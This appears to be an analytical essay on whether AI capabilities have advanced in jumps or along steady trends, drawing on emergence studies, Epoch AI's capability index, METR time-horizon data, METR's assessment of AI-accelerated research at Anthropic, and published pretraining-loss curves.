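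In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a task with so few skills to learn that the steps are visible. The network had to predict 16 bits, each depending on three of the 16 bits before it. The overall loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the network learned the rule for one more bit.

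They found similar behaviour in Pythia, a family of small language models that researchers had trained ten times at each size from different random starting values. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability they gave to the correct number stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive saved versions of the model. The timing differed from run to run. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, but all ten runs succeeded at each size from 160 million parameters up.

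The leap coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism a model uses to select which earlier words to use. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the leap, that version gained most of the ability. Because they measured a probability, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the leap. But these models had at most 410 million parameters, and the main tests each used a single example.

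Chance also affects comparisons between networks of different sizes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one network at each size could see either a smooth curve or a sudden breakthrough, depending on luck.

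Suppose a training run has a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success at three successive model sizes. One run at each size has about a one-in-four chance of producing two failures and then a success, which would look like a threshold at the largest size. Frontier developers face a similar problem because they cannot afford hundreds of full training runs.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset part of it and retrained it 80 times on news text with some MMLU questions mixed in. When these questions made up 10% of the data, some runs scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The runs also fell into separate groups by their loss on the questions, but not by their training loss. With 1.5 billion parameters, all runs scored at about chance or better.

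These results conflict with the idea that a better metric will always remove a jump, but they also weaken the idea that an ability appears at one critical size. Some minimum size seems necessary. In the addition experiment, successful runs appeared quite suddenly when the networks reached three layers, well before most runs succeeded. Larger models were more reliable in these experiments, and nobody has shown that chance matters as much in the largest models.

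The dispute remains open. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts much of the metric critique but reports abrupt changes in internal measurements of small models. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Why an average is easier to predict than one ability

Even without a jump, a specific ability can be hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines how multiple-choice scores are calculated, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer out of everything it could write. It then keeps only the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to one,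 and marks the question correct if the right option has the highest probability.

Researchers calculated how closely results on each question in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, tracked the computing power used in training. For about 90% of questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power. When only the listed answer options were considered, that share fell to 40%, and it was lower still for accuracy.

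Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 2%, but also raises that of a tempting wrong answer from 0.5% to 3%. Its answer changes from right to wrong, even though it gives the correct option more probability than before. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option too. The Brier score does not solve this, because it also depends on those probabilities.

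Such reversals partly cancel out over many questions and tests. Schaeffer and Schoelkopf's team cite Gadre and colleagues (2024), who found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks than when they studied single tasks. An index such as the ECI can therefore look steady even if every skill arrives abruptly. If 40 skills each switched from 0% to 100% at unrelated times over four years, their average would rise in steps of 2.5 points, about ten times a year.

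Averaging across skills produces a smooth trend only if the skills emerge at different points. Du and colleagues found four tests on which models began to beat chance at about the same loss, and an index built mainly from such tests would bend at that point. Developers could better anticipate a particular skill by testing for it directly in smaller models. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Snell and colleagues (2024) in which training a model specifically on a task made the ability appear at a smaller scale. Developers could use this as an early warning if they knew which ability to look for.

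## Has the released frontier moved in jumps or along a line since 2023?

On the ECI, the released frontier (the best score of any public model) has followed an almost straight line since 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That line rises by 14 points a year. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, ten models set records among those without reasoning, and their line rises by 6 points a year.

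Individual launches are close to the later line. The full version of o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) are the furthest above it, each by 1.6 points, or about six weeks of progress. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched as a new generation, is within a tenth of a point of the line. Forecasters at the time would have been further off than these gaps suggest, because the line was fitted to the same models. But a jump of 7 points, or half a year of progress, would still be visible, because the models before it would fall below the line and the later ones above.

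The steps between records have also shrunk. o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points and o1 beat o1-mini by 6.0, but no later model has beaten the previous record by more than 3.2. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the same pattern, in which the top model changes more often but each change brings a smaller gain.

The frontier is flat between records, so how fast it appears to rise depends on the end date. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose at 18 points a year. No model beat Fable 5 by the end of August, so the rate from October to 1 September was lower, at 13.5 points a year.

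### The bend of 2024

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for a change in the rate of progress without assuming a cause. It scored 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a record. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitting two straight lines that met at each one, and chose the date with the smallest squared error. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with record scores rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

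A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard scores, AIC and BIC, that penalise extra parameters. The broken line scored better on both. It also scored better in 90% of resampled datasets on AIC and about 80% on BIC. With only 17 data points, the size and date of the speed-up are uncertain. The 90% interval for the size runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not compare the broken line with a smooth exponential, which would have no break.

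Two lines that have to meet cannot represent a jump, so the April date, five months before o1-preview, may not mean that progress sped up before reasoning models arrived. If the frontier jumped and also began to rise faster in September 2024, the best such fit would place the bend earlier, to give the steeper line time to reach the higher level. The separate lines for the two kinds of model show how much earlier. They were 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024 and cross in early February if extended backwards.

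Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. On three measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a new index of mathematics tests), two separate lines that did not have to meet, one for models with reasoning and one for models without, performed best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The result held when the researchers filled in daily values between releases, so more frequent launches alone do not explain it.

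On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted the results best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change in the trend. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training by reward is easiest. Progress on messier work may have sped up less. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied.

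Reasoning is probably not the whole cause of the bend either, because models without it also sped up. Their rate of 6 points a year averages two very different years. The best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the next year, up to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI itself notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same few months, and the reinforcement learning could have helped both kinds of model. The slow first year also reflects what developers were trying to do. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* points out that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter.

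### Was o1 a jump?

That slow year matters when one converts o1-preview's lead into years of progress. The previous record was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0, from 20 June 2024. o1-preview scored 135.8 twelve weeks later. How far ahead of the trend this gain of 5.8 points in 0.23 years put it depends on the earlier rate:

| Choice of earlier rate | Points a year | o1-preview's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
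| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 20 months |
| Line for models without reasoning | 6 | 9 months |
| Rate before the April 2024 break | 8.3 | 5.5 months |
| From Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 3 months |
| Rate after the April 2024 break | 15.5 | less than 2 months |

Measurement error widens the range further. The 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, so even at a fixed rate of 8.3 points a year, its lead could be from two weeks to more than ten months. Using o1-mini instead, which scored slightly higher, adds one to two months to the lead in the middle rows.

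The size of the jump depends on when the rate changed. The jump almost disappears in the last row, but only if the rate had already changed in April. If it changed only when o1 appeared, the rows above are the relevant comparisons, and the jump is large.

Later releases rule out a jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress. If the frontier had jumped to the reasoning line in September 2024 and then continued to rise at 6 points a year, it would have reached about 148 by June 2026, but it reached 162. An acceleration in September with no jump also fits badly. If the frontier had risen from the old line at 14 points a year, it would have been at about 136 in December 2024, when o1 scored 142.7. Two explanations fit the ECI reasonably well: an acceleration that began some months before o1, or an acceleration together with a jump of about 4.7 points, which is nine months of progress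 at the old rate or four at the new one. There are too few models from the middle of 2024 to choose between them.

The time horizon gives less support to a jump at o1-preview. On METR's first task suite, the 50% horizon was 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22 minutes for o1-preview, a gain of a quarter of a doubling. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the expected gain over the twelve weeks between the two releases was 0.4 of a doubling, so o1-preview was slightly behind even the slow trend. But the interval for o1-preview's horizon ran from 12 to 41 minutes, so a moderate jump is still possible.

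### How METR's doubling time depends on the starting date

In January 2026 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. All three periods include the newest models, but the fits with later starting dates depend more on a few recent points. Epoch AI searched the METR data for a single break and found a much milder change, a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

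A single release can noticeably change the measured trend. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 162 minutes on the older suite, and five days later Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the horizon doubled every 166 days if the period ends with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and every 132 days if it ends with Opus 4.5. The uncertainty interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than twenty, so the difference could be mostly noise.

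The problem recurred in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the estimate's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

### Could the trend be a series of surges that run out?

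Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) offer a rival account of METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They argue that each breakthrough brings a surge that later flattens out, and that several overlapping surges can look like steady exponential growth. They first fitted one S-shaped (sigmoid) curve to the data for 15 frontier models, the newest of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

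The curve fitted those models far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But the error is in squared minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256 to the sum of squared errors, while missing a 5-minute horizon by a factor of two adds only 25. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair.

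Later releases went well past this first curve. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, here June 2025, when the frontier was at about 100 minutes, between o3's 91 in April and Grok 4's 110 in July. That implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer on METR's new suite, so a comparable ceiling there might be about 310 minutes. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was at more than twice that. The lower end of its interval, 5 hours, is about level with the ceiling, but by May the frontier on METR's chart had reached about 16 hours. Marcus notes this figure in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* but warns against reading too much into it.

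Their second model is harder to test. It treats a model's time horizon as a product,

*h* = γ₁ × *b*(*d*) × (1 + γ₂ × *r*(*d*)),

where *b* is the quality of the base model and *r* the quality of its reasoning. Both are sigmoids in the release date *d*, *r* counts only for reasoning models, and the two γs are constants. While both parts are growing, their growth rates add. Once the base model levels off, only reasoning is left to drive growth, and when that levels off too, progress stops unless developers find something new. The fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026.

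A shortage of computing power is a plausible cause of the second plateau. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, developers said in early 2025 that they could keep up their rate of growth in reinforcement learning for only one or two years before they ran short.

Up to about July 2026, however, the two-part model and METR's exponential give nearly the same horizons, so earlier releases can't be used to choose between them. No model beat Fable 5 on the ECI for twelve weeks in the summer of 2026, just when the two-part model predicts a slowdown, but an earlier 15-week gap between o1 and the next record did not lead to a lasting plateau. GPT-6 Astra made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 in September, and METR's November update, according to Newsroom America, showed continued gains on tasks with checkable answers. The predicted plateau had therefore not appeared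 by late 2026.

The idea of successive surges could still be right. Ge and colleagues say that their plateau depends on no further breakthroughs, and a new technique might have arrived in time to prevent it. But if anyone can add another sigmoid whenever progress continues, the theory fits every possible history. It can be tested only if it makes a dated prediction, as theirs did.

### One company's change of pace can look like everyone's

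The frontier is the highest score among all developers, so its rate of progress can change even if no single developer's does. Suppose company A is at 100 points and gains 5 a year, while company B is at 94 and gains 11. After a year both are at 105, and B takes the lead. The frontier then rises by 11 points a year instead of 5, although neither company's rate has changed.

By early 2024, OpenAI's best score had hardly moved since GPT-4, while Anthropic had been catching up at about 11 points a year since Claude 2 in July 2023. When Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in February 2024, the frontier began to rise at Anthropic's pace.

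In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company and concluded that OpenAI's rate had about doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores allow a check. Straight lines through the models that raised each company's own best score have these slopes:

| Company | First and last model | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 – August 2024 | 2 |
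| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro | September 2024 – April 2026 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2023 – September 2025 | 12.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 – June 2026 | 19 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | December 2023 – November 2025 | 18.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.7 Flash | November 2025 – August 2026 | 5.5 |

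The data confirm that OpenAI's progress sped up considerably in 2024, but not by how much. The first line rests on four models and starts with GPT-4, which was well ahead of its time. Starting instead with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, using Epoch AI's older dataset, gives a rate of 4.3 points a year before the change, and so a speed-up of about 3 times. Starting with InstructGPT, released two months before GPT-3.5, gives 9.7 points a year and a speed-up of about 1.5 times. "About doubled" is therefore a reasonable middle value.

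Anthropic's trend has no comparable bend in 2024. Its scores rose 11 points a year before Claude 3 Opus and 13 points a year from then until Claude Sonnet 4.5. Progress then sped up, but the rate less than doubled, and much of the increase comes from Fable 5, which scored almost 5 points more than the model Anthropic had released twelve days earlier. Without Fable 5, the later rate is 16 points a year, about 30% above the earlier one. According to Chan and Huamani, METR, which also saw Anthropic's unreleased models, estimated that the company's progress roughly doubled in speed over the past year.

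Google, by contrast, slowed down. Its later trend line has only three models, and the last belongs to its smaller Flash series, so the slowdown may reflect which models it chose to release. Neither Google's slower pace nor Anthropic's faster one visibly changed the frontier's trend before mid-2026, because OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records since September 2024. The frontier's steady rise of 14 points a year is largely OpenAI's own trend. Anthropic was 3 points behind the frontier when its pace began to change, and it took the lead only with Fable 5.

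Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. Frontier developers' revenue seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow to that of the field now that it had caught up with OpenAI. On the ECI, by contrast, frontier progress will speed up again if Anthropic stays in the lead and keeps gaining 19 points a year, even if no single release is a jump and every other company keeps to its old pace.

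## Did Anthropic's Mythos models mark a jump or a faster rate?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and some commentators thought it had departed from the earlier trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's gain on the capability index into about 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon. That would raise the 50% horizon from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. At the 89-day doubling time METR had measured since 2024, 2.86 doublings would take over eight months.

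Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI progress, called the model close to trend. METR's tasks could not settle whether it was, because they give reliable readings only up to 16 hours. If the 89-day trend had continued, a model arriving two months after Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about 19 hours, which the tasks could not distinguish from 87 hours. The 87-hour figure is a long extrapolation, since the longest horizon anyone had measured before then was 12 hours.

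The answer also depends on whether one uses Anthropic's own trend or the trend for the whole frontier. In June, for example, Claude Fable 5 improved greatly on Anthropic's earlier models but much less on the best models then available from any company.

Anthropic tracks its progress with an in-house version of the index, the AECI. In system cards, the documents on testing and risks that accompany its models, it has published estimates of how much that progress has sped up. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.7 times from the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model.

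A ratio of slopes alone cannot show whether progress sped up or jumped once. Suppose an index rises steadily by 15 points a year, apart from a single 7-point jump halfway through one year. A straight line fitted to that year's models, if they are evenly spaced, will rise by about 25.5 points a year, or 1.7 times the old rate. A single jump of that size could therefore produce a figure like the one in the Haiku card.

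### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and the use of AI agents. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

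METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering evidence other than benchmarks, METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Most of the team, but not all, agreed with this judgement.

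The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The assumption matters because Anthropic's models score near the top of many of its benchmarks, and the gain in ability shown by answering the few questions they still miss depends on how much harder those questions are than the rest.

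*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested this may be because its main analysis understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that its rate doubled.

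The difference between a jump and a faster rate matters to Anthropic's safety rules. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the rules set a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on the baseline, and METR acknowledges that the company's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

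### Why held-back models matter

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased Anthropic models in METR's data, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR placed unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees gained access. Infobae attributes the difference between the Haiku card's 1.7 and METR's 1.9 to these newer models.

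A jump and a faster rate would lead to different scores some months after the jump. The table uses a late rate of 29 points a year, which one reader took from METR's chart, and an old rate of 15 points a year, roughly 29 divided by 1.9. It shows points gained since October 2025 and assumes a 7-point jump in April, so that all the paths are level then.

| Explanation | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
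|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, then the old rate | 14.5 | 18.3 | 22.0 |
| Jump, then 1.63 times the old rate | 14.5 | 20.6 | 26.7 |
| Faster rate since October 2025, no jump | 14.5 | 21.8 | 29.0 |

By July the first and last paths are only 3.5 points apart, which is within the error of many scores. By October the gap is 7 points, so the newest models are the most useful for telling the two paths apart. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support a step at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the held-back models rule this out. Brinsa says more cautiously that those models make a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

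Brinsa's wording seems closer to what so few models can support. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. These two models add little to the public record, so much of the case against there being only a jump must rest on Model 4 and the later version of Model 3.

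### A jump and a bend together

Mythos may have marked both a jump and a faster rate, even if a jump alone is ruled out. dprkay, a user of the forum LessWrong, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. One version leaves out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and allows both a jump and a change of slope at Mythos Preview. dprkay found that this version matched the data quite well, with the slope after Mythos 1.63 times the earlier one.

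In the table, this combination ends up only 2.3 points below the path with a faster rate and no jump. AECI scores are too uncertain to tell the two paths apart from only a few models. The refit also relies on points taken from a published chart rather than the underlying data, and dprkay acknowledges that the whole pattern may be noise.

The timing of the bend also counts against the idea that Mythos itself caused it by helping Anthropic's researchers. They would have needed time to learn to use the model well, and the next training runs would have taken weeks or months. An immediate change of slope is more plausible if an earlier model, such as Claude Opus 4.5, had already begun to speed up the work. When dprkay assumed a delay of ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the later slope was 1.69 times the earlier one.

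dprkay's tentative conclusion is that Anthropic's progress ran at about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and reached about double only recently. That would reconcile the refit with METR's judgement about October, but it would also mean that the rate was still rising.

### What could have raised the rate?

Mythos began a new family of models, larger than Opus. A larger model can explain a jump, because a company that suddenly trains a much bigger network gets several months of ordinary scaling at once. Todd similarly described one striking result on agentic tasks as a single data point that might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. But size is a poor explanation for the faster rate, because by dprkay's reading, growth was faster both within the Mythos family (27 to 29 points a year, assuming Model 4 belongs to it) and outside it (about 35 points a year).

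METR also says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay suggests that this may apply only to the change of slope, so a one-off increase in compute could still have caused the jump at Mythos. dprkay finds it hard not to assume a jump because Mythos Preview was so much better than the later Opus 4.7. Alternatively, Anthropic may have trained Mythos Preview with the compute its trend predicted and given Opus 4.7 and 4.8 much less.

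Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can copy methods that others have already shown to work, and its progress should slow once it draws level. But Anthropic took the lead among public models in June, and the models it finished between July and October kept improving at the faster rate. Within the company, Opus may have been catching up with Mythos, since Anthropic could use distillation from Mythos to improve it. That would help explain why the Opus models improved faster than the Mythos family. This effect must be temporary, because Opus would otherwise overtake the model it was learning from, and by September Opus 5.5 was already close to the Mythos trend line. Distillation also can't explain why the Mythos models kept improving so quickly.

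The most serious alternative to AI-assisted research as an explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that the company was late to large-scale reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist, whose breakdown by company showed OpenAI speeding up in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, makes this case in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Nobody attributes OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist suggests that the same change, a year later, could explain Anthropic's speed-up.

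Two points support this explanation. The frontier as a whole did not double its speed a second time, though one might expect that if AI assistance were transforming research everywhere. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when Anthropic's bend began. However, Anthropic released its first model with extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the bend. The explanation therefore works only if reinforcement learning reached a much larger scale later that year, and outsiders lack the figures to check this.

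### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

The direct evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's staff. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, up from about half that a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought.

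Even if the answers were accurate, they would not imply that models improve 12 times as fast. If a project takes five days of staff work and five days of waiting for a training run, doing the staff work 12 times as fast cuts the total from ten days to about five and a half. The project as a whole is then not quite twice as fast.

The amount of code is a less subjective measure but has similar problems. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity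 gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast.

Hiring is another possible cause. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a different cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

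AI assistance is thus a plausible cause of much of the recent speed-up, but it explains the start less well. If Anthropic was late to reinforcement learning, its progress in 2027 should settle at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is speeding up research, Anthropic's rate should instead keep rising as its models improve, and OpenAI should speed up too, because its staff also use AI agents. OpenAI's released models showed no such change up to April 2026, but there is no comparable public record of the models it had held back.

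Benchmarks may also overstate the effect of any of these causes, because the AECI consists largely of tasks with checkable answers. The slower gains on real research tasks inside OpenAI also suggest this, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail about its own work.

### What readers must take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts that it could not describe publicly.

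The published 1.9 and its interval rest on the part of the evidence that METR could share. But readers cannot check the data behind METR's claim that training compute did not cause the acceleration, its grounds for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI, or the basis for its finding that no major bottleneck seemed likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR has limited confidence in that last finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

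Publishing the redacted material might not have settled these questions. METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risks that METR worries about. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

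Anthropic's earlier public account is a reason to be cautious about relying on the company alone. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

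METR disclosed limits to its independence. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

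## What do the laboratories' own training-loss curves show?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers usually keep this data secret. In the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers use loss to agree on common limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss describes the base model, before post-training, so these curves help show how much of the recent progress came from better base models.

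### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested its base models on a fixed snapshot of its internal code, which it had kept out of their training. It reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a value of 0.99 means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on average (geometric mean), and 0.76 means about 47%.

Pachocki links four values to new abilities:

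| Loss | Model | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| Below 0.80 | Later models | "Transformative" skills in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A further upgrade | Answers to open mathematics problems |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before it switched to the model with a training loss of about 0.76, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. Answers to long-standing questions then came one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects more new abilities as the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but he says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

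He also admits that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these loss values. He matched them to the losses afterwards, so the table doesn't help forecast what a model at 0.69 will do. The models with losses below 0.80, unlike GPT-4, also reason at length before they answer, so their mathematics results may be due as much to post-training as to lower loss.

### A bend in February 2026

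Two days later, METR published an analysis of the figures, which cover 13 models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper plots loss against release date and fits two straight segments, leaving an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up is roughly 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on both companies' curves.

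The steeper segment, which covers about nine months, is based on six models at most. At least seven of the 13 models came out before February 2026 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.2).

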